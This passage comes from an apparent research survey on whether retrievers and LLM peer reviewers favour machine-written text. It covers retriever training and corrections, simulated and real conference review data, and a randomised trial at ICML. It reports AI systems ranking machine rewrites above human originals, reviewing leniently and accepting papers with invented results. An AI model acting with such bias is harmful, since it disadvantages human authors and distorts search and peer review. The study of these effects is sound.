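These retrievers generally became more accurate, so poor training can't explain the change. The fine-tuned retrievers favoured the machine versions in 38 of 42 cases when most of those versions were shorter than the human ones, and in 34 of 42 when they were longer, so the preference doesn't depend on the machine text being shorter. Fine-tuning must have caused the change, since each network's design and pretraining stayed the same.

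### The style of relevant passages

The passages in MS MARCO predate current language models, so training on them didn't directly reward machine text. Huang and colleagues suggest that it rewarded a similar style. People tended to mark passages from the main text of news articles, encyclopedia entries and product pages as relevant. The unmarked passages include more forum posts, menus and fragments.

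To test this, the researchers compared the perplexity and the word specificity of the two groups. They measured specificity by *inverse document frequency*, which is high for words that appear in few passages:

$$\text{IDF}(t)=\log\frac{N}{1+\text{df}(t)}$$

$N$ is the number of passages in the collection, and $\text{df}(t)$ is the number that contain the word $t$. A passage's specificity is the median over its words. The table gives each difference in standard deviations.

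| Comparison in MS MARCO | Perplexity | Word specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Marked relevant, compared with unmarked | −0.214 | +0.047 |
| Machine-written, compared with human-written | −0.274 | +0.145 |

Relevant passages differ from unmarked ones in the same directions as machine text differs from human text, but the differences are small. If perplexity followed a bell curve, a random relevant passage would be more predictable than a random unmarked one about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. For specificity, the figure would be 51%.

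Both features are also only weakly related to the scores retrievers give. Over about 57.6 million pairs of queries and passages, the correlation between perplexity and relevance score was between −0.02 and −0.03 for the five retrievers trained on relevance labels. Perplexity therefore accounts for less than 0.1% of the variation in scores, most of which comes from whether a passage is on the right topic. At a correlation of −0.03, a perplexity 0.274 standard deviations lower predicts a rise in score of less than 0.01 standard deviations, though even a tiny effect can decide the order of two versions with nearly equal scores.

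### Two directions in the vectors

Style includes much more than these two features, so Huang and colleagues compared the vectors that a retriever assigns to whole passages. They subtracted the vector of each human passage from that of its machine rewrite and averaged the results to find the average direction in which rewriting moves a passage. They then took the vectors of MS MARCO passages marked relevant, subtracted from each the vector of an unmarked passage that shared words with the same query, and averaged again to find the direction from unmarked to relevant passages.

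They compared the two directions by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Two random vectors of 768 numbers have a similarity between −0.108 and +0.108 in 99.7% of cases. In most collections, the similarity between the two directions was above this range, so rewriting a passage with a language model tends to move it towards where the retriever places relevant passages.

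Vectors from a real retriever aren't spread evenly in all directions, so two unrelated directions could align more closely than random ones would. The researchers repeated the calculation 1,000 times with DRAGON's vectors, each time swapping the human and machine versions in about half of the pairs, chosen at random. None of the shuffles produced an alignment as strong as the real one.

The typical direction describes individual rewrites poorly. In the encyclopedia collection FEVER, individual rewrites had an average similarity of only 0.15 to it, and the rewrite of the entry "Infinity Watch" had −0.22, so it moved the other way. The alignment shows that the retriever's vectors for machine rewrites and for relevant passages share something beyond topic, but it doesn't identify which features of the writing matter. The shared part could be style or something else, such as how directly a passage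 states its facts.

### How a retriever learns to reward style

Retrievers usually learn by *contrastive training*. For each query, the retriever sees one passage marked relevant, called the positive, and several others, called negatives. Training raises the positive's score relative to the negatives' scores. Huang and colleagues show that with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the best possible score is

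$$\text{score}=\log\frac{P^{+}(d\mid q)}{P^{-}(d\mid q)}+C_q$$

Here $P^{+}$ is the probability that passage $d$ appears as a positive for query $q$, $P^{-}$ is the probability that it appears as a negative, and $C_q$ is the same for every passage. If $m$ stands for the passage's meaning and $a$ for its style, the first term splits in two:

$$\log\frac{P^{+}(m\mid q)}{P^{-}(m\mid q)}+\log\frac{P^{+}(a\mid q,m)}{P^{-}(a\mid q,m)}$$

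Suppose that, among passages with the same meaning, 60% of positives and 40% of negatives are polished. A polished passage's score then rises by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and a plain one's falls by the same amount. The retriever will therefore score a polished passage about 0.81 higher than a plain one with the same meaning. If positives and negatives were polished equally often, the style term would be zero.

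In this example, polish helps predict which training passages people marked relevant, so a retriever that favors polish fits its training data correctly. That preference leads to errors when a language model can give the same polish to any passage. The argument also requires a difference in style between passages of equal meaning, but the comparison of perplexity and specificity above doesn't hold meaning constant.

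Huang and colleagues tested the argument by training BERT on MS MARCO with different sets of negatives. Standard training combines two kinds. *In-batch* negatives are passages that people marked relevant to other queries, so they should be about as polished as the positives. *Mined* negatives are passages that a search system finds for the query but nobody marked relevant, so they come from the less polished part of the collection.

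| Negatives used in training | Average ΔNDSR@5 | Average accuracy (NDCG@5) |
|---|---|---|
| In-batch and mined | −0.099 | 0.493 |
| Mined only | −0.109 | 0.487 |
| In-batch only | −0.024 | 0.475 |
| Mined from passages relevant to other queries | −0.023 | 0.478 |

With in-batch negatives only, the average preference fell by about three quarters. Mined negatives are also harder to tell from the positive, so their difficulty, rather than their style, could have caused the bias. The last row tests this with negatives that match the query's words as mined ones do, but that all come from passages people marked relevant to some query. The preference stayed low, which makes the choice of negatives the best-supported cause so far.

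The averages overstate how much of the preference disappeared, because preferences for human text on some datasets cancel out preferences for machine text on others. When the researchers repeated the training with three random seeds and ignored the direction of the preference, its size fell from about 0.09 to 0.05. On TREC-COVID, the retriever trained with in-batch negatives still had a value of −0.182.

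The same account may explain two conflicting results for Natural Questions. All four of Xion and Nejdl's retrievers favoured human text on NQ320K after training on it. Huang and colleagues tested a public retriever trained only on Natural Questions, and it favoured machine text on all 14 datasets, with an average of −0.263. That retriever was trained with mined negatives, while Xion and Nejdl describe training on matched pairs and mention no mining. The two studies also used different retrievers and versions of the data, so this is only a likely explanation.

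General-purpose models often train on symmetrical tasks, such as matching two sentences with the same meaning. Either sentence can serve as the positive for the other, so positives and negatives shouldn't differ in style, and these models shouldn't learn a consistent preference. The effect of mixing such tasks with MS MARCO is less clear. The released version of E5 was trained on such a mixture. Xion and Nejdl found that it favoured machine text on SciFact and NQ320K, but in the survey a released E5 model showed almost no preference on SciFact and favoured human text on Natural Questions.

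### Perplexity and training together

The two accounts conflict over where the preference begins. Wang and colleagues call it inherent in retrievers built on pretrained language models, which had learned to use perplexity before machine text became common. If so, unsupervised retrievers should also favour machine text, but several don't.

Xion and Nejdl also measured perplexity using the retrievers themselves. They reattached BERT's word-predicting layer to each retriever and used it to compute the perplexity of the human and machine versions of a relevant passage. If the retriever favored predictable text, the version with lower perplexity should usually have received the higher score. On SciFact, this happened in 42.2% of pairs for the unsupervised Contriever and 46.1% for the Contriever trained on MS MARCO. Chance would give 50%, and no retriever they tested was far above that.

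This is strong evidence against a simple preference for low perplexity, because it compares versions of the same passage, as a search engine would have to do. But the evidence depends on whether the reattached layer still works after fine-tuning has changed the network beneath it. If it doesn't, the measured perplexities are mostly noise, and the agreement would be near chance even if the retrievers did prefer low perplexity. Wang and colleagues used much the same technique and found that the combined network still predicted words fairly well, but they tested a different set of retrievers.

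The accounts are compatible if perplexity is one sign of the style that relevance training rewards. Pretraining would enable the network to represent polished writing, and relevance labels would teach it that polished passages are more often relevant. A passage rewritten at a low temperature might score higher because its wording is more conventional, which would also lower its perplexity. The perplexity study's results are consistent with this explanation because it tested only retrievers already trained on MS MARCO.

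The training explanation is better supported because changing the training data changed the preference while the network stayed the same. It is still unclear which features of the writing matter most. Perplexity and word specificity explain too little, and Xion and Nejdl say the main open question is why some human-written training sets produce the preference and others don't.

### Remedies and their costs

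The simplest remedy when training a new retriever is to use only in-batch negatives. This lowered average accuracy by about 4%, from 0.493 to 0.475. Accuracy fell from 0.706 to 0.640 on DL19 and from 0.418 to 0.350 on the argument collection Touché-2020, but rose slightly on several others. Mining harder negatives from relevant passages recovered little of the average loss. A retriever may therefore learn something useful from ordinary web passages that it doesn't learn from polished ones. Dai and colleagues proposed instead adding a training constraint that counteracts the preference.

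For an existing retriever, Huang and colleagues remove the typical machine direction from every passage's vector. If $n$ is that direction, scaled to length 1, the new vector is

$$v'=v-(v\cdot n)\,n$$

For example, suppose a human passage is at (2, 1), its rewrite is at (2, 2), and $n$ is (0, 1). For a query at (1, 1), the passages score 3 and 4. After the correction, both are at (2, 0) and score 2.

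Real rewrites don't all move in the same direction, so the correction removes only part of the preference. The researchers estimated the direction from other datasets and applied it to the one under test. Over 14 datasets, this left 13% of ANCE's average preference and between 39% and 68% of the other four retrievers'. In an earlier test on five datasets, they estimated the direction from each dataset itself, and average accuracy fell by 0.003 or less. The correction also reduced the preference for passages by the newer generator Qwen3-32B, leaving between 24% and 52% of it.

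Wang and colleagues' correction adjusts the score instead of the vector, using the estimated effect of perplexity:

$$\tilde R=\hat R-\hat\beta_2P$$

With $\hat\beta_2=-0.5$, a passage with a perplexity of 2.0 gains 1.0 and one with a perplexity of 1.6 gains 0.8, so the more predictable passage loses 0.2 relative to the other. A search system can calculate perplexity in advance, and 128 pairs of human and machine passages were enough to estimate $\hat\beta_2$.

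The correction moved all 18 results away from machine text, but its strength was hard to control. On DL19, ANCE's Relative Δ for the top three search results went from −21% to +35%, so a preference for machine text became a stronger preference for human text. On TREC-COVID, TAS-B's went only from −73% to −37%, so it still preferred machine text. Most retrievers lost less than two points of accuracy out of 100, although the one built directly on BERT fell from 53.7 to 45.9 on TREC-COVID.

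The success of a penalty on low perplexity is weak evidence that perplexity causes the preference. Low perplexity is a common clue for detecting machine text, so penalizing it will rank machine text lower whatever causes the preference.

Huang and colleagues compared the two corrections for five retrievers on five datasets. Removing the machine direction left 51% of the preference, and correcting for perplexity left 65%. Nearly all of the difference came from ANCE (14% versus 83%) and coCondenser (52% versus 64%). For the other three retrievers, the two results differed by at most two percentage points.

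Whether a search engine should use these remedies depends partly on how it weighs the interests of authors and searchers. Wang and colleagues point out that authors have less reason to write if rewrites of their work outrank it, but that searchers may benefit when a rewrite is more coherent and easier to read. They therefore treat the strength of their correction as adjustable, so that a search engine can choose the balance.

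They also accept that predictability may be related to relevance, since a coherent passage can answer a question better. But language models are designed to produce likely words, while people don't aim for predictability when they write. Wang and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They suggest that a retriever could reward predictability only up to a threshold, but they don't test this.

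## Peer review, simulated and real

Academic conferences accept the papers that other researchers score highly. Authors now use language models to write papers, and reviewers use them to write reviews, so a preference for machine text could affect which research gets published. Reviewers score whole papers, whereas the selectors in the choice experiments saw only abstracts.

### A simulated conference

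Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, simulated a conference in which language models reviewed 200 papers. Half were real submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. A research agent wrote the other half on the same topics, using keywords from the real papers. DeepSeek-R1 supplied the ideas and DeepSeek-V3 wrote the text. Running experiments would have taken too long, so the agent predicted the results and based the papers on those predictions.

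DeepSeek-R1 also simulated three reviewers, who each scored every paper from 1 to 10, read a simulated author reply and scored the paper again. A simulated area chair, who sums up the reviews, added a seventh score. Papers that averaged at least 6 counted as accepted. In a trial on 100 real submissions, this procedure matched the conference's decision 73.7% of the time, though the trial left out papers with middling human scores.

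The simulation accepted 78% of the machine-written papers and 49% of the human-written ones. In pairs of papers with the same keywords, the machine-written paper scored higher 66% of the time and the human-written one 26%. The preference looks smaller in the average scores, which were 6.21 for machine-written papers and 5.94 for human-written ones, a gap of 0.28 points on a ten-point scale. The acceptance threshold happened to fall between these averages.

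To find out whether the machine's papers were better, Li and colleagues took the 15 pairs in which the reviewing model had most strongly favoured the machine's paper. Thirteen people with graduate-level training in computer science, three of them co-authors of the study, compared the papers without knowing who had written them, with two people judging each pair. They preferred the human paper in 17 of the 30 judgments (56.7%) and the machine's in 10 (33.3%), with three ties.

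If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about a quarter of the time, so the check doesn't show that the human papers were better. It does suggest that people don't share the model's strong preference in these pairs. But the pairs with the largest gaps are also the most likely to contain the model's mistakes, so the result may not hold for the other 85.

The invented results also complicate the comparison. A reviewer that accepts a paper reporting experiments nobody ran has made a serious mistake, but the cause may be a failure to detect false results rather than a preference for machine prose. A person could also have written up false results.

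Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, had three AI agents (Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code) run experiments and write papers. An automated reviewer that reads only the manuscript gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45, between its averages for rejected (5.34) and accepted (5.59) ICLR papers. The researchers also read each review and classified it as an acceptance or a rejection. By that measure, the reviewer accepted only 41% of Claude Code's papers, compared with 52% of the human papers that ICLR had rejected. So a model reviewer doesn't always favour machine-written papers. This one still missed many cases where the reported results or methods didn't match the underlying files, a problem in 31% of Claude Code's papers and 77% of Kimi Code's.

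### Style in whole papers

Li and colleagues attribute much of the preference to style. The machine's papers were shorter and had a more varied vocabulary, and across all 200 papers, variety of vocabulary correlated with the review score at 0.28. That correlation is weak evidence, because the machine's papers also scored higher, so the two would be correlated even if the reviewer ignored vocabulary.

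In a better test, a model polished the human papers paragraph by paragraph while keeping their content. With 40% of the text polished, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. This 0.25 increase is nearly as large as the original gap between machine and human papers, so wording could account for most of that gap, assuming the polishing didn't make the papers clearer.

*Style over Substance?* (2026) varied features of the wording in 504 ICLR papers. All six model reviewers preferred versions that expressed high confidence to those that expressed low confidence, for both accepted and rejected papers. They showed no significant preference between native and non-native English. Laurito and colleagues had suggested that models might mark down human prose for traces of the writer's background. The language result counts against that explanation for scientific papers, at least for traces of the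 writer's first language.

### The records of real conferences

Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, looked for the same preference in over 125,000 paper-review pairs from the machine-learning conferences ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. Nobody had recorded which papers and reviews involved a language model, so the researchers estimated this from word frequencies.

Suppose a word appears once in every 10,000 words of human text and 11 times in every 10,000 words of machine text. If a paper uses it at a rate of 3 in 10,000, a mixture of 80% human and 20% machine text would fit, because 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 11 = 3. The actual method uses the whole vocabulary. If $P(x_i)$ and $Q(x_i)$ are the probabilities of sentence $x_i$ in human and machine text, it finds the machine fraction $\alpha$ that maximises

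$$\sum_i \log\big((1-\alpha)P(x_i)+\alpha Q(x_i)\big).$$

Sharma and colleagues call a text "assisted" if $\alpha$ exceeds 15% and "human" otherwise. Their main analysis uses ICLR's records for 2024 and 2025, because ICLR also publishes its rejected papers. The average ratings, on a ten-point scale, were as follows.

| Paper | Human review | Assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
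| Assisted | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

Assisted reviews scored both kinds of paper higher, by 0.25 points for human papers and 0.63 for assisted ones. The apparent extra leniency toward assisted papers is the difference, 0.38 points.

A regression can adjust this figure for the paper's subject area:

$$Y=\beta_0+\beta_1X+\beta_2T+\beta_3XT+\text{area}+\epsilon$$

In the regression, $Y$ is the rating, $X$ is 1 for an assisted paper, and $T$ is 1 for an assisted review. Their product $XT$ is 1 only when both are assisted, so $\beta_3$ measures how much higher the rating is in that case, beyond the separate effects of $X$ and $T$. The estimate is +0.376, with a 95% interval from 0.221 to 0.532. Differences between subject areas explain almost none of this effect, but the regression doesn't adjust for the quality of the papers.

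### How weak papers can create the pattern

An invented example shows why quality matters. Suppose human reviewers give every weak paper a 3 and every strong paper a 6. Assisted reviewers give weak papers a 4 instead, and they score papers regardless of who wrote them. A quarter of human papers are weak, compared with 60% of assisted papers.

| Reviewer | Weak papers | Strong papers | Average for human papers | Average for assisted papers |
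|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3 | 6 | 5.25 | 4.20 |
| Assisted | 4 | 6 | 5.50 | 4.80 |
| Difference | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The simulated averages closely resemble the real ones. Assisted reviewers seem 0.35 points kinder to assisted papers, but only because more of those papers are weak. The reviewers treat assisted and unassisted papers of the same quality identically.

To see whether this happens at ICLR, Sharma and colleagues set aside one human review of each paper, used its rating as a measure of quality, and compared the remaining reviews. Among papers where that rating was 3 or less, assisted reviews gave ratings 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human reviews did. The gap nearly disappeared for better papers. Assisted papers made up 6.2% of the weakest group and 2.2% of the strongest.

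Models are also lenient when all the papers are human-written. *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (2025) found that every model it tested gave NeurIPS 2022 papers higher scores than human reviewers had given them before ChatGPT's release. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, had GPT-5-mini review 1,441 papers from NeurIPS 2022 and ICLR 2023. GPT-5-mini inflated the ratings of weaker papers, but its ratings of stronger papers were closer to those of human reviewers.

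However, leniency alone can't produce a difference of 0.38. By Sharma and colleagues' counts for papers with both kinds of review, about 52% of assisted papers fall in the weakest group, compared with 28% of human papers. If assisted reviews add 0.45 points for that group and nothing for the others, the apparent extra kindness toward assisted papers is (0.52 − 0.28) × 0.45, or about 0.11.

The rest seems to arise because human and assisted reviews went to different papers. If the assisted papers that received assisted reviews were somewhat better than the other assisted papers, assisted reviews would seem to favour assisted papers more than they did. Comparing two reviews of the same paper removes this problem. Among 10,945 papers with both kinds of review, scores in assisted reviews were higher than those in human reviews by 0.340 points for assisted papers and 0.244 points for human-written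 ones. The extra increase for assisted papers falls to 0.096 points ($p=0.058$), about what leniency towards weak papers would produce by itself.

When the researchers repeated this comparison within four groups of similar quality, the differences ranged from −0.09 to +0.37 and none was significant. The largest difference came from a group with only 29 assisted papers.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that the extra kindness is spurious. The same-paper comparison supports this conclusion but doesn't rule out a small real preference. Its p-value implies a margin of error of very roughly ±0.12, so the true figure could be as high as 0.2. In regressions within quality groups, the extra kindness was still about 0.5 for middling papers and 0.183 on a six-point scale at NeurIPS 2025, both statistically significant. But those regressions compare different papers, so they have the same weakness as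 the original estimate.

The researchers also point out that the effect is no longer significant among accepted ICLR papers. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the interval around the estimate of +0.134 runs from −0.120 to 0.387 and still includes the original 0.376. Papers usually need high ratings to be accepted, so looking only at accepted papers also removes many of the low ratings that would reveal a difference between reviewers.

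### Reviews written entirely by a model

In an assisted review, a person may have chosen the rating and used a model only for the text, so Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review papers from 2025 by itself. They then subtracted each paper's average human rating from GPT-4o's rating.

| Papers | Scale | Excess for assisted papers | Excess for human papers | Extra kindness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR, all | 1–10 | 2.248 | 1.623 | +0.625 |
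| ICLR, accepted | 1–10 | 0.674 | 0.712 | −0.038 |
| NeurIPS | 1–6 | 0.408 | 0.383 | +0.025 |
| ICML | 1–5 | 0.774 | 0.759 | +0.015 |

The apparent strong favouritism in the first row is statistically significant, but it could arise because GPT-4o rated nearly every ICLR paper between 6 and 7, whether it was good or bad. A reviewer that gave every paper 6.5 would exceed the human rating by more on papers that people rated lower. In the full ICLR data, human reviewers rated assisted papers 0.97 points below human-written ones, so this reviewer would appear to favour assisted papers by 0.97 points.

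GPT-4o's figure is smaller than that. If the 540 papers in this test resemble the full data, GPT-4o itself rated assisted papers about a third of a point lower than human papers. It was poor at recognising weak papers but showed no sign of preferring assisted ones. In the other three rows, nearly all the papers had been accepted, and the extra leniency almost disappears.

### Why the two studies differ

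The simulation showed a clear preference for machine-written papers, while the records show little or none. One reason may be that machines wrote more of each simulated paper. In the simulation, models produced everything from the idea to the conclusion. A real paper counted as assisted if its estimated machine-written fraction exceeded 15%, and a person would normally have done the research. A reviewer that responds to machine style would find less of it in such a paper.

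In real reviews, people also control how a model affects the rating. They can ignore its suggestions, ask it to be stricter or write the criticism themselves. Area chairs who use models, for example, evidently don't just copy the models' verdicts. Among papers with the same average rating and level of disagreement among reviewers, the odds of acceptance were about 24% higher when the area chair's summary was written with a model's help. But when GPT-4o made the decisions itself from the reviews of 230 papers, it accepted only 19%, compared with the 46.5% that the conference accepted.

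Detection errors could hide a real preference in the records. The method's word frequencies came from the abstracts of computer-science papers and from paraphrases by OpenAI's models, so it may miss text by Claude or Gemini and may work less well on reviews. The method flagged 3.3% of ICLR 2025 papers, while a survey that Sharma and colleagues cite found that 81% of researchers use language models somewhere in their work. Many papers classed as human probably contain some machine text, which would shrink any difference between the two groups.

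Selection affects both studies. Authors who rely heavily on a model may be less experienced, and reviewers who do may be more rushed or more generous to begin with. Comparing reviews of the same paper controls for differences between papers but not between reviewers. The simulation avoids this problem by having the same model review everything, but its machine-written papers are unusual because their results were invented to fit the story.

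### A randomised trial and other live tests

ICML 2026 avoided selection effects by randomly assigning some reviewers to a policy on language models. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compares a policy that banned the models with one that let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish reviews, but not to judge papers. On 940 papers that had reviews under both policies, average scores differed by 0.002 points on a six-point scale (95% interval −0.067 to 0.071). In a separate comparison of papers randomly assigned to one policy or the other, the conference accepted 27.0% under the ban and 26.5% under the permissive policy.

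These results measure the effect of the policies better than the effect of using a model, because many reviewers broke the rules. A detector classified 48% of sampled reviews as human-written under the ban and 35% under the permissive policy, a difference of 13 percentage points. If the policy changed only that share of reviews, an effect of half a point in each would fit within the interval. But in an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban and 91.5% under the permissive policy reported using a model. With a difference that large, the same interval allows an effect of only about 0.1 points.

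The trial is strong evidence that allowing limited help changes little overall. It doesn't show whether reviewers who use models favour machine-written papers, because these comparisons don't separate papers by how they were written. Small effects in opposite directions on different kinds of paper could cancel out in the overall result.

Evidence from other conferences is less controlled. In a survey about official AI reviews at the AAAI conference, only 13.8% of responding committee members said that the AI review had changed their evaluation of a paper (*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, 2026). At ICLR 2026, a detector labelled 21% of 75,800 reviews as AI-generated (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, 2026). On papers with both human and AI reviews, the average human score ranked a random accepted paper above a random rejected one 82%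 of the time, compared with 71% for the average AI score. Area chairs may give human scores more weight, which would contribute to this gap, but the result also fits GPT-4o's failure to tell good papers from bad.

### Which model wrote and which reviewed

Neither the simulation nor the conference records can show whether models prefer their own text. Sharma and colleagues know that a text resembles machine writing, but not which model an author or reviewer used. They would therefore count an author who used Claude and a reviewer who used GPT-4o as a match.

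In the simulation, the writer and the main reviewer were both DeepSeek models, so the result could be same-family preference. Li and colleagues also tried other reviewers on three of the ten topics. DeepSeek-R1 scored the machine-written papers 0.26 points above the human ones, GPT-4o 0.18 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 0.35. The DeepSeek reviewer is in the middle, which suggests a general preference. But one model wrote all the machine papers, so differences between reviewers could reflect how strongly each favours machine text of any kind.

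Differences in strictness can be much larger than this. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports on a conference where AI systems were the main authors. On a six-point scale, GPT-5 gave the 253 papers an average of 2.30, Claude Sonnet 4 gave 3.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 4.23. GPT-5 was the harshest reviewer even though GPT models had contributed to 62.5% of the accepted papers, more than any other family. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) also found Gemini more generous than OpenAI's and Anthropic's models when reviewing ordinary conference papers. Researchers who tested only Gemini, and only on machine-written papers, could easily mistake this generosity for a preference for machine-written text.

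Baumann and colleagues found that when GPT models rewrote papers, the scores from model reviewers rose by an average of 0.45 points out of ten. The gain tended to be larger with GPT reviewers than with Claude, but they didn't test rewriters from any other vendor.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) comes closer to a matched test, although its judges compare reviews rather than papers. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judged reviews by systems built on each company's models. If judges favoured their own family, the adjusted difference between the same-family judge and the others would be positive. For three simple reviewing systems, one from each company, the difference was between −1.0 and −2.7 percentage points on astrophysics papers. The second set of papers showed no sign of family preference either. The test can't detect a preference for machine-written text that all three judges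 share.

Zhang and colleagues had Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code each review all 117 papers, including its own, with access to the code and results. The 351 reviews are public, so anyone can use them to calculate an own-model premium, as Żatuchin did for product listings. But three models are too few for a conclusive permutation test.
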